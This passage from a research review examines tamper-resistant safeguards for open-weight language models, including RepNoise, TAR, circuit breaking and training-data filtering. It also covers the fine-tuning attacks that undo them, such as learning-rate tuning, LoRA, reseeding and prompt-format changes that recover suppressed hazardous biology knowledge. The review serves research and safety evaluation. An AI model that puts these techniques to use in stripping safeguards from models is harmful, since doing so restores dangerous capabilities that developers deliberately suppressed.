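Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, describe a method known as RepNoise that involves no simulated attack. It tries to strip the model's activations of the information it would need to produce harmful answers. Training minimises

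L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

L_stability is the prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign, as in the simplest form of unlearning. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

The noise term is new. Rosati and colleagues argue that a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its internal representation of that text remains intact, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect that representation to the model's output. Their results support this. They attacked a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model with 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, and an automatic classifier scored its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The unprotected model scored 0.72 to 0.74, and the model protected with only the stability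 and ascent terms did no better, at 0.70 to 0.77. Adding the noise term lowered the score to 0.12 or 0.13.

Rosati and colleagues claim less than these figures might suggest. They say the defence works against harmful examples it has not seen, provided these come from the same distribution as the examples used to build it. They also count a defence as successful if breaking it would take more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

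Circuit breaking also changes activations, but its designers built it mainly against harmful prompts. It compares the activations h that a harmful request produces with the activations h₀ that the same request produced in the original model, and trains the model until they are at right angles:

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) → 0

Circuit breaking stops a harmful request from leading to the internal state that used to produce a harmful answer. It reduces general ability only slightly. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, a model with circuit breaking scored 8.0 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the original Llama 3 and 6.3 for TAR. But after fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded against circuit breaking 84.8% of the time, more often than against the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR, a rival method, but their results are consistent with O'Brien and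 colleagues' finding that even training on encyclopaedia text disables circuit breaking.

Latent adversarial training has a simulated attacker like TAR's, but one that disturbs the model's activations and leaves its weights alone. At each step, it looks for a small disturbance δ that pushes the model as far as possible towards a harmful output. It then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves safely despite the disturbance:

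min_θ max_δ L(θ, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is high when the output is harmful and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Fine-tuning also alters activations, so a model that tolerates these disturbances might tolerate small changes to its weights too. But RMU combined with latent adversarial training was among the methods that Che and colleagues undid within 16 steps.

### Small changes to the attacks

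The most detailed test by other researchers is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They attacked the protected models released by the designers of RepNoise and TAR, testing TAR only on biology. They mostly used attacks that the designers had said their methods could resist, and consulted both groups to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly. Even so, shuffling the attacker's training examples and repeating each attack a few times was enough to produce successful runs against both defences.

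They also replaced the designers' own training software with a widely used library and kept the main settings the same. The attack now worked consistently against RepNoise, and the protected model became as harmful as an unprotected one. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

Another change affected only how the learning rate rose and fell during the attack. One of the designers' original attacks on TAR sometimes failed, but with the new schedule it recovered most of the model's biology knowledge every time. Qi, Wei and colleagues plotted the size of the weight updates to find out why. Under the original settings, the first few updates to a TAR model were very large and probably damaged it so badly that the rest of the attack achieved little. With a gentler start, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero.

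This casts doubt on the explanation for TAR's success. Tamirisa and colleagues chose an entropy loss partly because the alternative disrupted only the beginning of an attack. The new result suggests that the entropy version also depended heavily on the first few steps, and that an attacker who got past them met much less resistance.

The paper that introduced TAR had already reported that it does not withstand LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights. But only two of the 28 attackers used LoRA, and the main results were averages over all 28. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 28% and two restore it to 70%. The average is 31%, which looks like a success, but anyone who uses one of those two attacks gets the knowledge back. For a safeguard against deliberate misuse, the worst result is therefore more informative than the average. Qi, Wei and colleagues also point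 out that 20 of the 28 attackers used the same biology text with different training settings, so the tests were less varied than one would expect from 28 attackers.

### Was the knowledge gone?

The designers of both methods described them as removing information. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this claim by fine-tuning the models on text that did not contain that information. As in Chen and colleagues' test with retained material, any recovery would mean the ability had survived.

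Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. None of the examples contained a harmful answer, but they were not typical harmless examples, since earlier studies had already found that examples of these kinds weaken safeguards. The TAR model regained most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio after the researchers fine-tuned it on only the retain set, which is biology text covering knowledge that TAR's designers had meant the model to keep.

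Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar check with a different result. They fine-tuned a TAR model on economics text, and its score on economics questions rose by five points while its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The two results could both hold, because economics is further from dangerous biology than the retain set is, and the learning rate in the economics test was ten times lower. A company that fine-tunes the model on an unrelated subject at a low learning rate might therefore leave the safeguard in place, while an attacker could remove it with harmless biology text.

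In one case, testers recovered much of the suppressed knowledge without any fine-tuning, by asking for it in a different format. The first TAR model released scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio under the usual procedure, which gives the model a bare question and checks which answer letter it assigns the highest probability. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format, let the model reply freely, and had either people or GPT-4o identify the option it had chosen.

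The designers traced this fault to the training text meant to preserve the model's general abilities, which contained a lot of biology. They removed the biology and trained a second version. That version no longer gave away answers when the format changed, but it often produced gibberish in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Qi, Wei and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another language model. On 100 basic biology questions, perplexity was 3.8 for the original model's answers, 5.0 for the first TAR version's and 16.4 for the second's.

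The damage went well beyond biology. The next table compares Llama 3 with the second TAR version before any attack. In the last two rows, higher numbers mean a less safe model.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
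| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where the loss of about ten points looks moderate, but that test missed the collapse in mathematics. Judging by the last two rows, the training that suppressed biology knowledge also seems to have weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

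### From thousands of steps to hundreds

An early version of TAR's abstract said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The February 2025 revision changed "thousands" to "hundreds". The designers do not explain the change, but an appendix they added to the paper gives a likely reason.

Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR's resistance depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. TAR's designers then traced this to a fault in the software that feeds examples to the model. The software had ignored their settings for random shuffling and used its own default. As a result, their tests were easier than they had intended, because the attacks presented examples only in orders that the model had already been exposed to in simulated attacks.

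With the fault corrected, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, then the runs diverged. They report the same pattern for nearly all their other attackers.

The 500-step figure depends on the attacker's settings. When Qi, Wei and colleagues used the gentler learning-rate schedule, the loss did not plateau in this way. For Che and colleagues, 16 steps were enough to overcome two other methods designed to resist fine-tuning.

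Casper and colleagues reviewed these and about ten other studies in 2026. They note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but they estimate that the best methods last only "around several hundred steps" when other researchers attack them. A few months earlier, in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) gave a lower estimate of a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

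Neither figure comes from a single experiment that attacked every method in the same way, so both are best read as rough expert estimates. The number of steps also depends on the model, the batch size and what counts as failure. But the gap between designers' claims and outsiders' results is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

Casper and colleagues add that when a method does survive longer fine-tuning, the model tends to lose much of its general knowledge and fluency, as it clearly does with TAR.

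Most of the detailed tests used Llama 2 and Llama 3, both released before 2025, but these defences have not done better in newer work. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that two attacks involving no training raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### The case for partial resistance

The designers of these methods can reasonably reply that they never promised complete protection. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited budget, because someone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could build an unprotected model from scratch. They say tamper resistance supplements other measures and raises the initial cost of an attack, but that attackers can eventually get around it. By that standard, going from about 20 steps to 500 is progress.

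They also have some evidence that TAR can be improved. When they made the simulated attacks longer, from 8 steps up to 64, the resulting models resisted for longer, so a developer could increase resistance by using more computing power. When one kind of attack broke an early version of TAR, they added it to the simulated attacks, and that attack's average result fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to what random guessing would give. They expect the same approach would work against LoRA.

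Patching of this kind helps only before release, while attackers can keep trying new methods on a downloaded model for as long as they like. A model trained against some attacks therefore also needs to resist those its developer did not think of. TAR's failures against LoRA and against a slightly different learning-rate schedule are discouraging.

When TAR keeps dangerous knowledge suppressed during an attack, the attacked model usually loses its general abilities too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. That is fair for attackers, but the researchers acknowledge that an honest user could ruin the model by accident if their training data included some of the restricted material.

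Qi, Wei and colleagues credit both groups with early progress and agree that a safeguard can be useful even if it only raises an attacker's costs or survives harmless fine-tuning. They object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They compare the problem to the certification of safes, where one standard rating means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating specifies what the safe can resist and for how long, without implying that nobody can open it. A similar rating for a language model would have to name the kinds of fine-tuning it covers, and TAR's would have had to exclude LoRA.

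Researchers agree less about how much resistance these methods can ultimately provide. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR, latent adversarial training and similar methods each train against a narrow range of attacks, and suggest that using a wider range, training longer or starting earlier, during pretraining, might produce stronger resistance. They also consider it possible that no method applied after pretraining can remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

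## How much longer do models last if they never learned the material?

Models that never learned the dangerous material usually withstand more fine-tuning than models trained to refuse or forget it. In the best-known experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned such models adversarially for up to 10,000 steps and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Later results vary more. In one comparison with unlearning, the advantage ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on how the researchers had removed the material.

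An attacker can eventually teach the missing subject to any model that never learned it. How long that takes depends on the subject, the model and the text the attacker has.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that did not know the biology tested by WMDP-Bio but were otherwise normal. Their filter has two stages.

The first stage searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and treats it as suspicious if it contains at least two of them. A Llama model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers on the dangerous topics, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in other biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage, which takes little compute because it only searches for words. In tests, the list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

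The second stage is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each suspicious document is dangerous. The researchers removed any document that scored above 0.0105. They set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more question-and-answer examples. The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some text twice to make up for the removed text.

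Filtering added little computation. The most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier in both phases, added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed for training, and the weak filter added 0.61%. The increase in machine time was proportionally larger. A filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training one model, but a developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

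The next table gives scores before any attack. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The completion test presents each of the four options separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests. General ability is the average score on four ordinary benchmarks.

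| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the completion test and lost little or no general ability. They still scored well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they could rule out some of the options. To check whether the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one just because they were unused to the format, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

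The table also shows that the experiment had little room to measure recovery. The unfiltered model knew only a modest amount of this biology, so restoring everything the filters had removed would raise the score by just 8 to 12 points. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, by comparison, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. It is unclear whether filtering would hold up as well in a model that could learn more.

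### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues used the attack described earlier, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to train and had done poorly in other researchers' tests.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning far longer than the others. It is harder to tell how much performance they had recovered by the end, because O'Brien and colleagues show recovery only as curves, without a figure for the remaining gap to the unfiltered model. They describe the models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the lost performance taking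 up to 10,000 steps to recover, which would mean that no protection was left by the end of the attack. The 10,000 steps are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on how long these models last against this text, not as an attack they are known to withstand.

Filtering did worse than circuit breaking in a few tests. In one, the researchers searched for a disturbance to the model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. This attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice but not on the completion test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance improved the models' general ability to pick answers. Circuit breaking was also more effective against prompts that contained worked examples. The filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which circuit breaking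 prevented, so the two methods may work best together.

The researchers also tried training models on false information, hoping to make them even harder to teach than models that had never learned the material, but this failed. They had another language model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the second phase of training. This slightly slowed learning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the models' scores on other measures. The researchers suggest that even false text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

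O'Brien and colleagues compare their attack with earlier ones by listing the largest budgets in ten other studies that tried to bring out dangerous biology knowledge. The next table shows four of these budgets and their own. The last column multiplies the largest batch size by the largest number of steps, which may overstate the earlier budgets because the two maxima can come from different experiments.

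| Study | Distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attack ran for ten times as many steps as that of Qi, Wei and colleagues but processed only about two and a half times as many examples. The entry for Tamirisa and colleagues also seems too low, since they report attacks of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. The attack on the filtered models was still long for the field, but less exceptional than it appears from the step counts.

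### Later tests on medicine and proteins

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

They compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out only the medical tokens inside a document. If a news article about a war contains two sentences about a disease, for example, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. They tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In removal, a blank marker replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them.

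To measure the damage, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. If C is the compute spent on the filtered model and C′ is the smaller amount that gives an unfiltered model the same loss, then

slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. This means the token-removal model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

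The advantage under attack was much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate took the fewest steps. They did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model needed 3 times as many, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many.

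The figure for documents is surprisingly low, since O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and found an advantage of more than ten times. Part of the difference probably comes from the level of recovery at which the models were compared. The RMU model improved steeply at the start of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually. A test that measures only the time to complete recovery does not show this early difference. The two studies also used different subjects, filters and unlearning methods, so it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

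Maiwald and colleagues applied the test to protein language models, which process chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. The models learn by guessing hidden amino acids, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release them with open weights and, as a precaution, leave viral proteins out of the training data.

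The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Their widest filter also removed proteins that closely resemble viral ones, 4.8% of all sequences in total. Performance on other proteins barely changed. At 3 billion weights, a slightly narrower filter lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124.

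Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The smallest models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within 500 steps. The largest needed 3,000 to 5,000 steps to recover fully at predicting hidden amino acids, which cost less than $80. Each step used 262,144 tokens, at least eight times as many as in the biology attack on Deep Ignorance, so the attacker used up to 1.3 billion tokens in total. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, but the recovery was consistent enough across sizes that chance is an unlikely explanation.

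Their results also qualify the finding that harmless fine-tuning does not give filtered models the knowledge they lack. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins improved its predictions for viral proteins enough to close 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model improved even more from the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind. The models of O'Brien and colleagues had learned nothing about dangerous biology from general encyclopaedia text, but here the filtered model learned a skill from the protein measurements that carried over to viruses. Filtering therefore withstands harmless fine-tuning only when the training data contain little that helps with the missing subject.

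Both studies suggest that filtering removes more ability as models grow, because larger unfiltered models gain more from the dangerous text. Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues found the same in 2026 for language models with up to 5 billion weights.

The studies disagree on how model size affects how much fine-tuning recovery takes. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens relative to pretraining. They may disagree partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

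### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which is no help to a developer whose model has already learned the material. Distillation offers another way to reach a similar result. A new model, the student, learns by copying the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. For each piece of text, training reduces

KL = Σ p_T(i) · log( p_T(i) / p_S(i) )

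where p_T(i) and p_S(i) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i as the next one. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly.

Lee and colleagues combined distillation with unlearning in 2025. They suppressed the unwanted ability in a teacher model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a student with random starting weights to copy the teacher's outputs. The teacher's weights still contained the ability, but its outputs no longer showed it, so the student had little opportunity to learn it. The student acquired the teacher's useful abilities and resisted relearning much better than the teacher did.

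Training a new model this way takes a lot of compute. A variant called UNDO uses less by keeping the unlearned model and mixing random noise into its weights, which damages the hidden ability along with everything else. The damaged model then relearns its useful abilities by copying the undamaged one. More noise makes the result more resistant to fine-tuning but also makes the repair take longer. In experiments on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

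That is less compute than training again from the beginning, but far more than the extra 1% or so that filtering requires if a developer plans ahead. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tested distillation on models of at most 500 million weights, with attacks of at most 500 steps. Distillation has therefore faced a much weaker test than filtering.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

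Knowledge localisation lets the model learn the dangerous material but tries to keep it in one place. Before pretraining, the developer reserves some of the weights for the dangerous subject. Training then uses a technique called gradient routing, which controls which weights each text can change. In simplified form, the update to a weight w is

Δw = −η · m · ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss, and m is a switch set to 1 or 0. When the model trains on dangerous text, m is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all the others, so only the reserved weights learn from it. After training, the developer deletes them. Maiwald and colleagues note that this can produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else.

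Localisation might also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. Rathi and Radford switched some labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, although a developer could partly compensate by removing more text. With localisation, the reserved weights already handle the dangerous subject, so in principle they may also absorb much of what the model learns from dangerous documents that were not labelled.

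Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained one model on two languages and removed its knowledge of one, then trained another on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method removed as much unwanted knowledge as filtering while keeping more of the wanted knowledge. Under adversarial fine-tuning, their model needed seven times as many steps as an RMU model to regain its original performance on the removed subject. This falls between the 1.5 and 13 times that Rathi and Radford found for their filters, though the models and subjects differ.

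The main drawback is that localisation must run throughout pretraining, so a developer who already has an ordinary model would need to train a new one. Part of the compute also goes into weights that the public version won't contain. For a developer who wants both versions, however, one run may take less compute than training a filtered and an unfiltered model separately.

### Where filtering has disappointed

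The most important negative result comes from gpt-oss, a widely used model. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from its training data, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues, who tested the model for the company, found the filtering ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much compute they used for filtering, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't. The gpt-oss filter may have missed too much, or the model may have pieced the knowledge together from what remained.

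Size could be part of the problem, since gpt-oss-120b is many times larger than the models in the successful experiments. Larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether these models need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse once a model can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses.

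*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), by Wei, Che and colleagues, found that narrow filters, which leave out individual species or genera, gave biological models little protection. Casper and colleagues cite this as evidence that filtering does not work for niche scientific topics. The protection was probably weak because related organisms have similar genes, so a model can learn much about a missing virus from its relatives.

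The protein experiments suggest that the breadth of the removed data matters. Maiwald and colleagues removed whole families of viruses, which are broader groups than genera, and the models did not make up for this by learning from other families. In a model with 650 million weights, removing only the families that infect humans, 0.11% of all sequences, had almost two thirds of the effect of the widest filter. A filter that removes little data can therefore work before an attack, provided it also removes close relatives. Fine-tuning still restored the missing ability, even when the researchers had removed all viruses.

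Filtering has had the least success with toxic text. In 2025, two groups trained language models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful material, then gave them ordinary safety training (Maini and colleagues, *Safety Pretraining*; Kenneth Li and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*). Some of these models were easier to push into bad behaviour with prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

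### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues think these results are mixed because filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents. A propensity needs no special facts, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues similarly think the evidence favours filtering for entire fields of science or engineering, but not for simple propensities or niche topics.

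O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-weight models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They fine-tuned both for about 1,200 steps on examples of complying with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. Circuit breaking protected both models better than filtering did.

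This supports the explanation but doesn't test it cleanly, because the biology and compliance experiments differed in model size, filter, training data and measure of success as well as in the kind of behaviour. A better test would filter facts from one copy of a model and a propensity from another, then attack both in the same way.

The explanation fits what fine-tuning has to achieve in each case. Restoring biology knowledge requires thousands of separate facts, whereas restoring compliance only requires showing the model what kind of answer to give, which a few dozen examples can do even if the model has never seen harmful text. Filtering makes an attack as slow as teaching the model from scratch, so it gives little protection when that is quick.

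Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the others normally. The researchers suggest that it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut isn't available for toxicity, because toxic remarks mostly consist of ordinary words that appear elsewhere in the training data. By contrast, the model filtered by removing whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who wants to add refusals to a filtered model therefore can't assume that every kind of filter will allow it.

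Other results show that the distinction is too simple to predict how long a safeguard will last. OpenAI's filter targeted technical knowledge and apparently achieved little. Document filtering of medicine, an entire technical field, withstood fine-tuning only 1.5 times as long as unlearning did. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins overcame even a filter that covered all viruses. Removing a whole field may be necessary for lasting ignorance, but it isn't sufficient. How long the ignorance lasts also depends on how thorough the filter is and how easily an attacker can find the missing material, and protein sequences are mostly public. For dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training text could be an attacker's main obstacle, because WMDP's producers spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and really hazardous material would be harder to collect.

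The distinction is also hard to apply when harmful and useful knowledge overlap. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need to understand many of the same weaknesses. A filter broad enough to keep a model ignorant of attacks could also make it useless for defence, and they leave open whether filtering can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge.

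## What makes a measurement of resistance trustworthy?

A measurement of tamper resistance is trustworthy if the researchers tuned the attack to the model they were testing, repeated it with different random seeds and checked that the attacked model still worked. Many published tests skip at least one of these steps, so the same safeguard can look strong in one paper and weak in another at the same attack budget.

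### The learning rate

Calculus explains why the learning rate matters so much. In one step of the simplest kind of training, an attacker moves the weights θ against the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With a learning rate η, the new loss is approximately

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

where H is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term lowers the loss, but the third can raise it. At a very low rate, both terms are tiny and the attack makes little progress. At a very high rate, the third term dominates and the step can damage the model.

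*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training step reduces the loss if the learning rate η is below 2/σ, where σ is the strongest curvature in any direction. If a defence raises σ from 100 to 1,000, this limit falls from 0.02 to 0.002. An attack at a rate of 0.01 might then work on the original model and fail on the defended one, while a rate of 0.001 could work on both. The proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped loss that real language models don't have, but it shows how a defence could pass a test at one learning rate merely by changing which rates work.

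Results for RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's activations on harmful text into noise, depended heavily on the attack's learning rate. Rosati and colleagues report harmfulness of at most 0.13 in their main results, but add in an appendix that a higher learning rate raised it to 0.74, the same as for an unprotected model. Rates more than about 2.7 times that one ruined the model's writing. A researcher who tried only a low rate and a very high one could have missed the successful attack.

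### Random seeds

Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so researchers can repeat a run exactly or change the seed to see how much the result depends on chance.

RepNoise's measured resistance depends heavily on the random seed. The defence withstood three passes through the harmful examples with one seed but failed during the first pass with another, at the same learning rate. Rosati and colleagues used a third seed, a common default, for all their reported results. They say they did not report an average because the method was so sensitive to the seed, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

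Nguyen and colleagues later compared RepNoise with their own method, BECON, which flattens the loss on harmful text around the released weights so that an attacker's first training steps barely reduce it. Lower scores mean a less harmful model.

| Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |

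RepNoise clearly beats the rival method on the first seed but clearly loses on the other two. A paper that used only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise higher. Three seeds are few, and the comparison comes from the rival method's designers, but RepNoise's designers had already reported the same instability.

Models without such a defence seem to vary less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning several models five times each on the same data, changing only the seed. Harmfulness rose substantially every time. The most variable model, a Llama with about 1 billion weights, had final scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. One run would have been enough to show that safety had declined, but not to compare two models whose scores differed by a few hundredths.

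TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, is also inconsistent. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang regards even one success as a serious risk, because an attacker who has downloaded a model can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

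1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Researchers who ran the attack only once would most likely report that the safeguard had held. They should therefore publish the number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the worst result.

### Steps, examples and tokens

The results of even a well-tuned attack are hard to interpret if its budget is unclear. Researchers count budgets in steps, examples or tokens, and reviews sometimes confuse these units. For example, Casper and colleagues remark that new defences are claimed to resist thousands of harmful *examples*, but Hossain and colleagues write *steps* when they cite this remark.

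The number of examples an attacker trains on can be much larger than the number of training steps. With batches of 64, one pass through 10,000 examples takes only 157 steps. Changing the batch size while keeping the number of steps fixed therefore also changes how much data the attacker uses.

Counting examples ignores their length, which can range from a short answer to a long passage from a scientific paper. Maiwald and colleagues' attack on the largest protein model took at most half as many steps as O'Brien and colleagues' biology attack but used more than twice as many tokens. Tokens are also an imperfect common unit, because an amino acid and a fragment of an English word carry different amounts of information.

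A thousand training steps take a similar amount of computing whether the attacker repeats 100 examples or draws on 50,000, but the attacker has to collect far more material for the larger set. A complete description of the attacker's budget therefore gives the number of distinct examples, their length, the batch size and the number of steps.

### General ability

Fine-tuning can make a model compliant but nearly useless. Hossain and colleagues saw this when they searched for the most harmful result with no other condition. Full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, highly compliant, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, with up to ten options per question instead of four.

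Their utility constraint rules out such results by limiting the loss of MMLU-Pro score to 10%. It mainly stops researchers from mistaking fluent nonsense for dangerous advice. They acknowledge that real attackers may not need to meet it. Someone who wants help with one narrow task might accept a model that has lost its knowledge of history and law.

How well it does this depends on the test of general ability. An earlier version of the paper used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that starts at 45%, losing 10% of its score means about six fewer correct answers, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could decide whether an attack counted. In that version, changes in MMLU-Pro scores after an attack closely tracked changes in programming and instruction-following but only weakly tracked those in mathematics, so a model could satisfy the constraint after losing much of its mathematical ability.

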